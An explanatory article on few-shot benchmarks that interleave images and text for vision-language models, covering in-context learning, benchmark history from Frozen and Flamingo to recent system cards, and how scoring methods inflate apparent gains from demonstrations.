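# Few-shot benchmarks with interleaved images and text for vision-language models

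## What a few-shot test with interleaved images and text is

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text; some also produce images. Testers usually ask such a model zero-shot questions. They give it an image and a question about it, such as how many dogs it shows, with no solved examples, and check the answer against the correct one. A few-shot test puts solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question. Each demonstration consists of an image, a question and the right answer. The unsolved item that follows is the query, and the demonstrations and query together form an episode, one complete test prompt. Researchers call such a prompt interleaved because images and text alternate in it.

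Each demonstration counts as one shot, so a 4-shot prompt has four demonstrations and a zero-shot prompt has none. A few-shot benchmark is meant to measure how well a model picks up a task from the demonstrations, an ability known as in-context learning. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. The demonstrations affect the answer only because they are part of the input, and they do not carry over to the next prompt.

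The vocabulary comes from research on text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave the model between 10 and 100 demonstrations, such as English sentences with their French translations, and then one more sentence to translate. The standard alternative was fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights on thousands of labelled examples for every new task. They defined only the procedure and deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. For images, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes it as contested whether current models learn from the pictures at all, and lists several studies that trace the gains mainly to the text and format of the demonstrations.

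### One episode, worked through

A small arithmetic puzzle shows what such a test demands. It belongs to VL-ICL Bench, a collection of ten few-shot tasks that Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024), in *VL-ICL Bench*, put together at the University of Edinburgh. Each picture shows two digits with a question mark between them, and the question mark stands for plus, minus or times. According to ys-zong's dataset page for *VL-ICL Bench*, the result never appears in the picture. It comes as text, after a question whose wording is always the same: "What is the result of the following mathematical expression?" A 2-shot episode could look like this:

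| Part of the prompt | Picture | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 ? 3 | 4 |
| Demonstration | 2 ? 5 | 7 |
| Query | 4 ? 6 | left for the model |

The model first has to read the digits from the picture, since the question contains none. Then it has to infer what the question mark means. From 1 and 3, addition gives 4, subtraction gives −2 and multiplication gives 3; from 2 and 5, they give 7, −3 and 10. Only addition fits the answers. Finally, the model has to calculate 4 + 6 and write 10.

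A single demonstration would have been enough here, but some demonstrations are ambiguous. A picture of "2 ? 2" with the answer 4 fits both addition and multiplication, and "7 ? 0" with the answer 7 fits both addition and subtraction. A second demonstration usually shows which operation is meant.

An error in one of the three steps can also affect the others. Suppose the model misreads the 1 in the first picture as a 7. The demonstration then becomes 7 and 3 giving 4, which is subtraction, and a model that trusted it would answer the query with −2. Its inference and arithmetic would both be correct, but the tester, who sees only the −2, cannot tell this model from one that read every digit properly and guessed the wrong operation. Zong and colleagues list the wrong operator as a very common mistake on this task, but the mistake alone is not enough to identify which step failed.

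Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9, the benchmark uses 80 for demonstrations and the other 20 for queries. Each query pair occurs once with each of the three operations, for 60 queries in all. A query picture like "4 ? 6" therefore appears three times, with 10, −2 and 24 as the correct answers, and nothing in the picture or the question distinguishes the three cases. Without the demonstrations, a model could get about a third of the queries right by always adding, but could do little better except by luck.

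### The general form

Zong and colleagues write the problem in a form that covers every test of this kind. The model estimates

$$p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, I, S)$$

which is the probability of an answer $y^*$, given the query $x^*$, an instruction $I$ and the demonstrations $S$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and it is there to show that they are fixed: everything that varies from one episode to the next stands to the right of the bar. In the puzzle, $x^*$ is the picture "4 ? 6" together with its question, and $y^*$ should be "10". The demonstrations are pairs, $S = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$, where each $x_i$ is a picture with its question and each $y_i$ its answer. The asterisk marks the unsolved item. A zero-shot test drops $S$ and leaves $p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, I)$, and what a few-shot benchmark tries to measure is the difference that $S$ makes.

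The instruction $I$ is optional, and its wording needs care because it can give away the task that the demonstrations are meant to teach. For the puzzle, Zong and colleagues tried no instruction, a short one ("Induce the mathematical operator and calculate the result.") and a longer one that names the three candidate operations. None of these reveals which operation to use, whereas an instruction to add the two numbers would make the demonstrations superfluous. *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states the task outright in some prompts, so that the model only has to carry it out. This makes it possible to distinguish difficulty carrying out a task from difficulty inferring it.

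The braces in $S$ denote a set, which has no order, but the demonstrations in a prompt do have an order. The meaning of $S$ also varies between papers. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) use $S$ for the support set, the pool from which the tester draws demonstrations, and $C_q$ for the context of demonstrations placed before the query $q$ in the prompt. Zong and colleagues call the demonstrations themselves the "support set". In either notation, the pool and the test queries have to be separate, or a query could appear among its own solved examples.

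The same form also covers tasks in which $x$ contains several images, and some in which $y$ is an image that the model must generate. To get an answer, the tester can either let the model write freely and compare the text with the correct answer, or supply a list of candidate answers and take the one to which the model gives the highest probability. With either method, one episode gives little evidence of a model's ability, so a benchmark's score is an average over many episodes. Zong and colleagues also ran each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results.

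### Three uses of several images

A prompt with many images is not necessarily a few-shot prompt. Zhu, Hessel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multimodal C4* that the interleaved format used for independent solved examples can also hold requests like "What do image A and image B have in common?" Benchmark names and model announcements often don't distinguish between these uses.

In the request about images A and B, a single question covers several images. *MuirBench* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) consists of 2,600 multiple-choice questions of this kind, with two to nine images each and 4.3 on average. A model might have to order pictures to match a description, or count objects across all of them. Every image is part of the problem, and none is a solved example. Wang and colleagues call the capacities behind in-context learning "fundamentally different" from those their questions test,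 since in-context learning is about adapting to a task and their questions are about combining evidence.

A prompt may also contain many images because a user sends several photographs in a conversation or because the input is a series of video frames. Some papers call this "in-context" too, but Zong and colleagues object that it does not fit the definition, because there are no input-output pairs from which to learn a rule. Their objection would not rule out videos used as demonstrations. The Video-MME benchmark tests comprehension with questions about clips. In *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), by contrast, one to four short clips demonstrate how a task works, and the model must then perform it in one of 37 interactive environments.

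A test is few-shot only if solved examples come before the query. Someone who already knows the rule wouldn't need those examples, and could solve "4 ? 6" from the query picture alone. Asking what images A and B have in common isn't few-shot by itself, because image A is part of the question and nobody can answer without it.

Some tests are still borderline. *MIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts multi-image tests into instructions about several images, knowledge-seeking (the prompt supplies pictures and text as reference material) and in-context learning. One in-context task has no instruction. Its demonstrations take a form like "rabbit: 3", and the model must work out that it should count rabbits. But in one knowledge-seeking task, the model gets labelled reference pictures of similar-looking things and must name the one in a new picture. That is hard to tell apart from an in-context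 task in the same benchmark, where the model learns which label goes with which kind of image. The main difference is that one task is multiple-choice and the other requires a short written answer.

*OMIBench* (2026) combines these uses. Its olympiad problems have several images each, and the demonstrations in its few-shot prompts include all of their images. If every problem had three images, a 4-shot prompt would contain fifteen, including three for the test problem. The number of images in a prompt therefore doesn't reliably show the number of shots.

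A model that compares images well does not necessarily learn well from demonstrations. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the open model mPLUG-Owl3 scored 86.4% on comparing images, above GPT-4o's 80.7%, while MMICL scored 53.7%. They reported in-context results for only four open models, leaving out those whose accuracy fell with more demonstrations. The four included MMICL but not mPLUG-Owl3.

### How models came to accept such prompts

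Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Frozen, the first system to apply GPT-3's few-shot prompting to images, in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021). They kept the weights of a pretrained 7-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained a second network to turn each image into two vectors of the same size as the model's word vectors. The language model processed these as two more items in the sequence. Frozen was trained on about three million single images with captions, so its training included no prompts with several images. It could still handle such prompts because the language model encodes relative positions, which lets an image appear anywhere in the text.

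On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, Frozen's accuracy rose from 29.5% with no demonstrations to 38.2% with four. A version with every image blacked out also improved, from 26.2% to 33.3%, so most of the improvement was possible without images. The Frozen paper also used "task induction" for the explanatory text before the examples, roughly the $I$ of the formula. Later work mostly uses the phrase for the opposite case, where the model must work out an unstated rule.

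*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), also from DeepMind, made interleaved prompts its main interface. It again started from a frozen language model, but it added new layers to feed in image information and was trained on whole web pages as well as captioned pictures and videos. The pages came from a private collection of about 43 million. Each training sample had at most five images, yet the model kept improving with up to 32 demonstrations. With 32, the largest version beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 tasks. Training a small Flamingo without the web pages lowered its overall score from 70.7 to 53.4, while leaving out the captioned images lowered it to 60.9. Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompts contained two solved examples with the pictures removed, which complicates comparisons because the model already had a sample of the expected answers.

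DeepMind did not release the pages, so other groups built public equivalents. Zhu and colleagues started from an existing text corpus, fetched the images from the original pages and paired each image with a sentence using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Their dataset, Multimodal C4, had 101.2 million documents and 571 million images. Researchers at Hugging Face, in *OBELICS* (2023), kept the images where they appeared on the web page and collected 141 million documents with 353 million images. Their model IDEFICS, which has 80 billion parameters like Flamingo, scored 65.9% on VQAv2 with 32 demonstrations, compared with Flamingo's 67.6%.

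These corpora contain very little that looks like a few-shot prompt. They consist of news stories, recipes, travel pages and the like, and the median OBELICS document has one image. But they give models practice at predicting text from a mixture of earlier text and pictures, and that seems to carry over. Some models got worse with more demonstrations, which Liu and colleagues blamed on a lack of such training or of fine-tuning on few-shot prompts. The choice of task must also have played a part. Mantis was among the models Liu and colleagues left out, and in the same year Zong and colleagues found that one version's score rose from 0% to 84.3% on a task that taught it made-up names for things in pictures.

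## How testing settled on one image and no examples

Early papers on interleaved prompts varied the number of demonstrations. Flamingo's main results table had separate rows for zero, four and 32 shots, and OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, open models built along the same lines, came with similar tables. Developers had trained these models to continue a document rather than to answer requests, so testers usually showed them what they wanted through a few solved examples.

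In 2023 instruction-tuned models took over. Researchers fine-tuned language models on requests paired with good replies, and did the same for vision-language models with conversations about a picture. LLaVA, one of the first such vision-language models, could answer a question about a photograph with no examples. To compare these models, researchers wanted tests that simply asked questions, and five came out between June and November of that year: MME, MMBench, SEED-Bench, MM-Vet and MMMU. Zong and colleagues observed that by 2024, studies of vision-language models mainly reported zero-shot scores from suites like these. The studies covered in-context learning with a few sample outputs or a secondary measurement on question answering and captioning.

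### From one picture to a score

An item in the style of MMBench might pair a picture of a dog lying to the left of a bicycle with the question "Where is the dog in relation to the bicycle?" and the options A (left), B (right), C (above) and D (below). The model receives the picture, the question and the options, and writes "A", or perhaps "The dog is on the left." A program, or a second language model if the reply is wordy, matches the reply to an option. The model gets one point for A and none for anything else.

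To guard against random guessing, MMBench presents each four-option question four times, shifting the options by one place each time, and a model gets the point only if all four answers are right. This lowers the chance of earning the point by guessing from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256. A model that always answers "A" earns nothing, because the right answer is under A in only one of the four rounds.

The model answers every item without seeing a solved one, and its points are then averaged. Suppose a suite has 200 items, 40 of them on spatial relations, and a model gets 30 of those right and 112 of the other 160. It scores 75% on spatial relations and 71% overall, and the 71% is usually the figure in comparison tables.

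The other suites differ mostly in the form of the answer. MME has two questions for each picture, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, so a model that always says yes gets half of them right. Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) write in *FEWMMBENCH* that MME's questions range from whether an object is present to everyday knowledge, such as whether someone needs an umbrella on a sunny day. MM-Vet allows free-text answers, which GPT-4 grades. GPT-4's prompt includes solved examples to show it how to grade, but the model under test gets none.

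MMMU has about 11,500 college-level questions, including five in each of 30 subjects set aside as a "few-shot development set". This followed MMLU, a text benchmark whose users commonly put five solved questions in front of each new one. But the MMMU paper compared models zero-shot, and that became the convention, so the published rankings didn't use the examples.

### What current model reports measure

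Companies usually release a model with a system card, a long document about the model's tests and risks. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, has a multimodal section with four tests. In Chartography, the model reads specialised charts. In the BenchCAD task Anthropic ran, it writes code that rebuilds an industrial part from rendered views. In OSWorld 2.0, it operates a computer through screenshots, and in GDP.pdf, it answers requests about professional documents. Two tests elsewhere in the card are also relevant to vision. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, some of which include images, and ARC-AGI is a collection of grid puzzles with a hidden rule.

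| Test | What the model receives for one question | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chartography | One chart | None described |
| BenchCAD (images to code) | Several rendered views of one part | None described |
| OSWorld 2.0 | A running series of screenshots, for up to 500 steps | None described |
| GDP.pdf | PDF documents | None described |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Text, sometimes with images; number not given | None described |
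| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Grids; whether as pictures or text is not given | Typically around three |

Only one of the six tests supplies solved examples, and Anthropic does not count it as a multimodal test. Only Chartography clearly follows the 2023 pattern of one image per question. Models now face whole documents and long runs of screenshots, but testers still rarely give them solved examples.

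"None described" does not necessarily mean that a test used no examples. BenchCAD, for instance, comes with a reference system prompt, which could include a sample program without anyone calling the test few-shot. Anthropic mentions correcting a typo in it but does not print the prompt. The table also covers only one company, which chooses what to publish.

The less detailed information available on other developers' models suggests the same pattern. The comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Only one of its fourteen benchmarks, Chartography, is labelled as visual. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on it, Gemini 72.5% and Astra 71.0%. Vellum, a software company that reviewed OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra, found OSWorld 2.0 and ScreenSpot-Pro among the computer-use tests. In ScreenSpot-Pro, the model has to locate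 a described element in a screenshot.

Composite indices, which merge several tests into one number, use the same procedures as their component tests. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, gave GPT-6.2 Astra 78.0% on its Vision Evals on November 27, 2026, against 71.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The index combines five tasks, including object detection and reading text, and Roboflow gives every model the same samples. In the online demo next to the scores, visitors add an image and run the model on it. In the summer of 2026, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed MMMU-Pro among the component tests in a passage on the ratings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU that also gives the model a question, one or more images, and a set of answer options. These examples don't cover the whole industry, and they offer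 little evidence about Chinese developers such as the makers of Qwen and Kimi.

Developers still vary test conditions. The Flamingo paper showed that accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and Anthropic now plots Chartography scores against the amount of computation the model uses, with and without tools that let it crop the image and run code on it. Tools raised Fable 5.1's score on Chartography from 42.6% to 86.2% but made almost no difference on GDP.pdf (85.4% without, 85.1% with). The card shows how much a model gains from thinking longer or from cropping a chart, but not how much it would gain from seeing four solved charts first.

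### Harder pictures instead of examples

Surge AI said it built Chartography because models were scoring highly on earlier chart tests. According to the company, models of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation had largely solved ChartQA, an older benchmark. Leading models now score around 90% on CharXiv, and several exceed 80% on *ChartMuseum* (2025), a set of 1,162 triples of image, question and answer that thirteen computer scientists wrote by hand around 928 real charts. Surge AI blamed the high scores on simple chart types, short chains of reasoning, answer formats that leave few options, and grading that ignores how precisely a chart can be read. Chartography has harder charts, questions written by professionals who use such charts, and an accepted range for each answer, but each item is still an image, a question and an answer.

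One of its published tasks is about a riprap apron, a bed of stones that keeps water leaving a pipe from washing the soil away. The model sees an engineering design chart and must give the apron's minimum downstream width for a 48-inch pipe and a flow of 73 cubic feet per second. The right answer is 30 feet, and the grader accepts 29 to 31. Anthropic ran all 100 tasks five times and averaged the results, so Fable 5.1's score of 42.6% corresponds to 213 accepted answers out of 500.

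When Surge AI published the benchmark in 2026, the best model scored 45%. By November, three companies had models above 70%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements, and on this test the gain over Fable 5.1 was nearly 29 points. If the earlier pattern holds, a harder set of charts will come next.

### Several images, still no examples

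From 2024 on, a separate group of benchmarks, including MuirBench, used more than one image per question. MMIU is larger than MuirBench, with about 11,000 multiple-choice questions covering 52 tasks, such as tracking an object from frame to frame or comparing two views of a scene. Mantis-Eval is much smaller, with 217 items that involve comparing things like the sizes or weights of objects in different pictures. Newer chart suites include questions about pairs or whole sets of charts, and models' accuracy on them falls steeply as the charts get more complicated.

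All of these are still zero-shot. The tester sends one prompt per question, checks the chosen option and averages the scores, much as in the example of the dog and the bicycle.

MIBench is a partial exception, since one of its three parts tests in-context learning. Dogan and colleagues list it with MMIU among benchmarks that "do not provide structured demonstrations", which is true of MMIU but not of that part of MIBench. They also write that VL-ICL Bench "relies on zero-shot prompting", although Zong and colleagues report its accuracy at every number of shots. Their survey therefore makes few-shot image tests look even rarer than they are. A few more have appeared, including V-ICAL Bench, which uses video demonstrations, and OMIBench has some few-shot prompts alongside its olympiad problems. These benchmarks remain a small minority, and none of them appears in Anthropic's comparison table.

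Even FewMMBench shows the strong influence of the older format. Dogan and colleagues built it specifically to test learning from demonstrations, with nine tasks and 250 queries for most of them, but they drew the items from existing collections, including MMBench, SEED-Bench and MME. For questions about events over time, which need several frames, they joined the frames into one composite picture. The model therefore receives a multi-image question as a single image, preceded by demonstrations.

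### Why the examples dropped out

Many models of 2023 could not have taken a few-shot test with images. Dogan and colleagues describe early systems as generally limited in handling several image-text pairs in one prompt, and treat GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used model with vision, as the turning point. Zong and colleagues note that developers typically trained on single-image tasks. In the 2024 MuirBench paper, open models trained on single images still scored below 33.3%, while GPT-4o reached 68.0%. Anyone who wanted to rank every available model had to use one image per prompt, which ruled out demonstrations with their own images. Benchmark designers were probably reacting to these limits, though this is an inference. The limits don't explain current practice, since a model can now work through hundreds of screenshots in one task.

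The supply of ready-made data is a weak explanation for why most researchers ran no few-shot tests. It could just as well have encouraged them, since every triple of image, question and answer can serve as a demonstration for another one with no new annotation. Dogan and colleagues made their demonstration sets this way. Zong and colleagues suggest that researchers measured in-context learning through question answering and captioning "presumably" because the datasets and scoring code already existed, but this is a guess about which few-shot tests people chose, not why most people ran none. The existing data can explain why few-shot tests so often contain questions that a model can answer without the examples.

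Instruction tuning has better evidence behind it. Dogan and colleagues tested 26 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that the instruction-tuned ones did well zero-shot and gained little from demonstrations. Some got worse. If examples don't raise a score, a company has little reason to spend time on them or to publish the result. That last step is conjecture, since developers rarely explain why they left a test out. There is also a catch in the finding. The FewMMBench questions state the task in full, so a model that follows instructions has nothing left to learn from a demonstration except perhaps the form of the answer. The result shows that examples are unnecessary for questions of this kind. It doesn't show that instruction-tuned models have no use for examples where the question leaves something out. (The evidence on question answering and captioning, where the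 gains are similarly small, comes mainly from Zong and colleagues.)

Prompt length was once a real obstacle to testing with examples. Each image turns into many tokens, the units in which a model processes its input, and Zong and colleagues point out that prompts with several images strained the context length of the models they tested. Today the added cost is small. Suppose an image takes 1,500 tokens. Eight examples then add 12,000 tokens to a prompt, which cost just under 10 cents at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens. Running the 100 Chartography tasks five times with eight examples each would add $48. If every prompt opened with the same eight examples, the extra cost would fall to a few dollars at most, because Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input that its system has recently processed and stored.

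Developers pay for tests far more expensive than few-shot benchmarks. Anthropic ran each of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 five times with a limit of 500 steps per run, or up to 270,000 steps. Token cost may have helped establish the habit of testing with one image and no examples, but it cannot explain why the habit persists.

A few-shot score may also depend on which examples the tester picks. Researchers take this problem seriously, and Dogan and colleagues, for example, add estimates of uncertainty partly because the order of the demonstrations can change the answer. But this doesn't show that the problem is why developers test without examples, and they accept similar problems in other tests. Anthropic reports results on DRACO, a test of research reports graded by a language model, even though the choice of grader can shift absolute scores by 10 to 25 points. On OfficeQA Pro, a test with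 questions about old Treasury bulletins, Anthropic reports a score of 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5 when the documents are supplied as extracted text. The software company Databricks got 57.9% for Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, by supplying the pages as images. Companies publish such scores with a note on comparability, and they could do the same for a few-shot test.

Momentum probably explains much of the rest. A company announcing a model wants to compare its score with those of competitors' models and its own previous model, and those scores are zero-shot. A 4-shot result on Chartography could not be compared with any of them. Nobody has tested this explanation either, but unlike limits on image input or the price of tokens, it does not weaken as models improve.

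### The case for the bare question, and its limits

There are good arguments for testing models on one image with no examples. Much ordinary use looks like this. Someone photographs a rash or uploads a graph and asks what it means, without first preparing four solved examples. Surge AI makes a similar point about professional work, where an oncologist reads a survival curve or an engineer takes a wind speed from a contour map without being given worked examples.

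Failures are also easier to trace with a single image than in the "4 ? 6" puzzle, where a wrong answer doesn't show which step went wrong. Chartography doesn't require models to infer a rule from examples, so Surge AI could sort the errors into types: models overlooked thin or faint lines, followed the right curve but read off the wrong value, or misinterpreted three-dimensional plots. In one flow diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed the three thinner ones beside it. This pattern would have been harder to establish with four more diagrams in the prompt.

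Testing without examples is also easier to repeat, because every model sees the same charts and is scored against the same accepted ranges, and no one has to choose which examples to show. Scores can still vary between reports. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a score of 42.6% on Chartography in the system card and 44.8% on the later Fable 5.2 page, both without tools. That difference of about two points is small compared with the nearly thirty points the leading models gained in a few months.

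Surge AI's own results counter the first argument. One of the apron questions, apparently the one about the 48-inch pipe, has a flow below the range plotted for that pipe. Engineers then use the lowest plotted value on the curve. Neither the prompt nor the chart states this convention, and every model missed it. Most extended the curve past its end, and one invented an unrelated formula. Surge AI reasonably reads this as a gap in professional knowledge. But an engineer who wanted such work from an assistant could also show it two or three finished calculations, at least one with a flow off the end of the curve. A few-shot test measures whether the model can learn the convention from those examples, and a zero-shot test does not. Office work is full of similar local rules, such as how a firm rounds its figures or which defects it counts as serious, and people often teach them by example because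 nobody has written them down.

Fixed examples would resolve most of the worry about repeatability. ARC-AGI already uses them. Each puzzle comes with its own input-output pairs, so every model sees the same examples and no random draw adds noise. The scores are easy to compare and have risen fast. Fable 5.1 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so current models can infer an unstated rule from about three examples. But the rules concern patterns in grids, so the scores give no direct evidence about charts or photographs, where a model must first work out which of many visible details the examples share.

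## Why question answering and captioning hardly test learning from examples

Researchers who gave vision-language models solved examples mostly used questions about photographs and requests for captions. Scores usually rose with the number of examples, as Flamingo's did, and papers reported the rise as in-context learning. Zong and colleagues suspected that the models were mainly learning how to word their answers so that the scoring program would accept them, and they changed the scoring to check.

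### One experiment, two ways of scoring

Zong and colleagues chose three popular tests. MathVista has mathematical questions about pictures such as charts and diagrams. VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. COCO asks for a short description of an everyday scene. Each model saw zero, one, two, four or eight solved examples before a new item. They write of six models, but their full results list seven: OpenFlamingo, Otter, IDEFICS, InternLM-XComposer2, Qwen-VL-Chat, LLaVA-Next and Emu2-Chat.

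The first round of scoring used the standard methods. On MathVista and VizWiz, a program checked whether the model's answer matched the reference answer as a string of characters. On COCO, it computed CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording resembles captions people wrote for the same picture. A language model then replaced the program. On MathVista, it extracted the answer from the tested model's output. On VizWiz, it judged whether the answer and the reference meant the same thing, and on COCO, it rated each caption from 1 to 10.

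The averages below, calculated from their full results, cover six of the seven models.

| Test | Scoring | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Exact match | 14.1% | 21.4% |
| MathVista | Language model extracts the answer | 22.5% | 22.3% |
| VizWiz | Exact match | 35.5% | 43.0% |
| VizWiz | Language model judges the meaning | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| COCO | CIDEr | 101.5 | 115.4 |
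| COCO | Rating from 1 to 10 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The missing model is LLaVA-Next, whose scores collapsed under both scoring methods. On VizWiz, adding eight examples lowered its score from 54.1% to 0.4% by exact match and from 55.3% to 2.5% according to the judge, so the wording of its answers cannot be the cause. Its developers trained it on one image at a time, and it turns each image into 576 tokens, so eight examples and a query exceed its 4,000-token window.

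For the other models, exact-match accuracy is roughly a product:

$$\text{exact-match accuracy} \approx a \times f$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers that are right in substance, and $f$ is the share of those right answers that also have the accepted wording. A lenient judge accepts any wording, so its score estimates $a$. With no examples, IDEFICS scored 0.5% on MathVista by exact match and 22.5% with extraction, so $f$ was about 2%. With eight examples it scored 21.0% and 23.5%, so $f$ was about 89%. The exact-match score rose by 20.5 points, but the estimated $a$ rose by only one point.

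Zong and colleagues conclude that the lenient scoring almost completely removes the benefit of examples. This is accurate for MathVista but slightly overstated for VizWiz, where the average gain shrank from about 7.5 points to about 3. Under the lenient scoring, adding examples lowered InternLM-XComposer2's score on VizWiz, but the other five models in the table still gained 4.7 points on average.

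The judge also made mistakes. If it accepted every correct wording, its scores would never be lower than those from exact matching, but IDEFICS with two examples got 45.3% on VizWiz by exact match and 40.7% from the judge. This may be because the judge's prompt has room for only one reference answer, while standard VizWiz scoring uses several people's answers. The judge's errors are about as large as the remaining gains.

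The caption ratings are even weaker evidence. Zong and colleagues name GPT-3.5 as the judge in their text but LLaVA-Next in their results table. GPT-3.5 could not have seen the pictures, and LLaVA-Next would have been rating its own captions as well as those of other models. The rating instructions also reward detail and creativity, whereas Zong and colleagues think CIDEr scores rose because the models learned to write shorter captions, closer to COCO's style. Learning to write shorter captions could therefore raise a model's CIDEr score and lower its rating.

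### How a right answer can score nothing

Suppose someone photographs a can and asks what flavour it is, but the picture is too blurred to read. The reference answer in VizWiz is "Unanswerable". A model given no examples replies "I don't know". That is as good an answer as the picture allows, but it gets no point because the strings differ. If one of four solved examples has the answer "Unanswerable", the model can copy that word and get the point without getting any more information from the photograph. A judge that compares meanings would accept both replies.

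Answer length can cause the same problem. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where OpenFlamingo lost a point for a correct answer because it used two words and the reference had one.

Examples in question answering and captioning probably teach a model little besides the format of the answer. Zong and colleagues point out that detailed perception and common-sense knowledge limit models on these tests, and a handful of examples can't supply either. Knowing that the bus in one photograph is red does not help a model identify the colour of the next bus. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* similarly argues that examples from general question-answering collections have so little to do with the query that models tend to learn only the format from them.

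Examples can improve the substance of an answer as well as its wording. If a model guesses "tomato" without examples but correctly replies "unanswerable" with them, the judge should count the improvement. *From Introspection to Best Practices* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 500 unanswerable questions about pictures. Eight randomly chosen examples raised the accuracy of OpenFlamingo's 4-billion-parameter version from 12.0% to 76.2%, and GPT-4o's from 28.2% to 33.4%. A model that declined every question would have scored 100%. To discourage this, Xu and colleagues drew the examples from a pool in which half the questions had real answers. Some of the gain that remained when a judge scored the VizWiz answers may have come from models declining at the right times, but Zong and colleagues did not separate this from changes of wording.

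### The same models on text

These models may have been unable to learn from a prompt. To test this, Zong and colleagues gave three of them, and the language models they were built on, the same text-only tasks. AGNews involves sorting news items by topic, TREC involves sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, and MIT Movies involves picking out details from sentences about films.

The six models could still learn from a prompt after vision was added. With eight examples, they gained an average of 9 points on AGNews, 26 on TREC and 33 on MIT Movies. Every model improved on every task, except InternLM-XComposer2, which stayed at 84% on AGNews. Eight examples raised LLaVA-Next's score on MIT Movies from 47.5% to 89.2%, while the same number had lowered its score on VizWiz to 0.4%.

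The contrast doesn't prove that the examples in the text tasks taught the models more than the answer format. Zong and colleagues did not report more lenient scores for these tasks, and part of the gain on TREC may come from learning the dataset's category names. LLaVA-Next's results on MIT Movies suggest something similar. One example lowered its score to 29.9%, and four raised it to 85.1%. Perhaps the model took one example too literally and needed several to learn the range of possible answers.

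### Whether the task needs the examples

Huang and colleagues sort few-shot tasks by whether the query alone determines the answer. Questions about photographs and requests for captions are in what they call Case I, where the task is clear from the picture and the question, and a model can attempt it with no examples. The "4 ? 6" puzzle and naming things with made-up words are in Case II, where nobody could work out the right answer without the examples.

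Exact matching blurs the distinction between Case I and Case II. The question about the can is Case I in meaning, but it doesn't specify whether a refusal should read "I don't know" or "Unanswerable", so choosing the wording is a small Case II task. Examples help with the wording because nothing else in the prompt reveals it, and a lenient judge removes wording from the score. Captions fit the scheme less neatly. Huang and colleagues describe Case I tasks as having solutions that the query uniquely determines, but many different sentences can describe a picture correctly.

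### Recognising a task and learning one

The other useful distinction is about what a model does with the examples. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, a model works out from the examples which familiar task it faces and then relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from inputs to answers. They define pure recognition by an equation:

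$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

If a model makes the same predictions when it sees each example's input paired with its answer as when it sees the inputs and answers in two separate lists, then the pairing makes no difference, and shuffling the answers among the examples would not change the predictions.

Pan and colleagues tested this on 16 text classification datasets, with language models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Film reviews show how the three conditions work:

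- **Gold:** Each review comes with its correct label, positive or negative, so a model can use both recognition and learning.
- **Random:** The labels are still "positive" and "negative", but chance decides which review gets which. A great film may carry the label "negative", so only recognition can help.
- **Abstract:** Meaningless symbols such as 0 and 1 replace the labels, and the prompt doesn't mention sentiment. A model can succeed only by learning the mapping. Pan and colleagues drew a new mapping for each prompt, because they found that models already associate "0" with negative.

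Given eight examples with random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points, and the smallest OPT model by about 5. But accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as the models got larger and the number of examples grew. With abstract labels, small models did poorly and large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model were as accurate as they were with correct labels. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

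By this definition, learning an answer format is part of recognition, because the answers alone reveal it. From "blue", "two", "frisbee" and "Unanswerable", a model can learn that answers are a word or two long and how to decline a question, without knowing which picture each answer belongs to. This fits Frozen's improvement on VQAv2 even with every image blacked out. It also suggests that gains from format should level off once a model has seen enough answers. IDEFICS's exact-match scores on MathVista leveled off in this way: 0.5%, 5.5%, 16.6%, 20.5% and 21.0% at zero, one, two, four and eight examples.

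Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to images in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*. They treat captioning mainly as recognition, since a model can copy the style of the example captions without understanding the example images. They warn that rising scores on such tasks can hide the fact that a model is ignoring those images.

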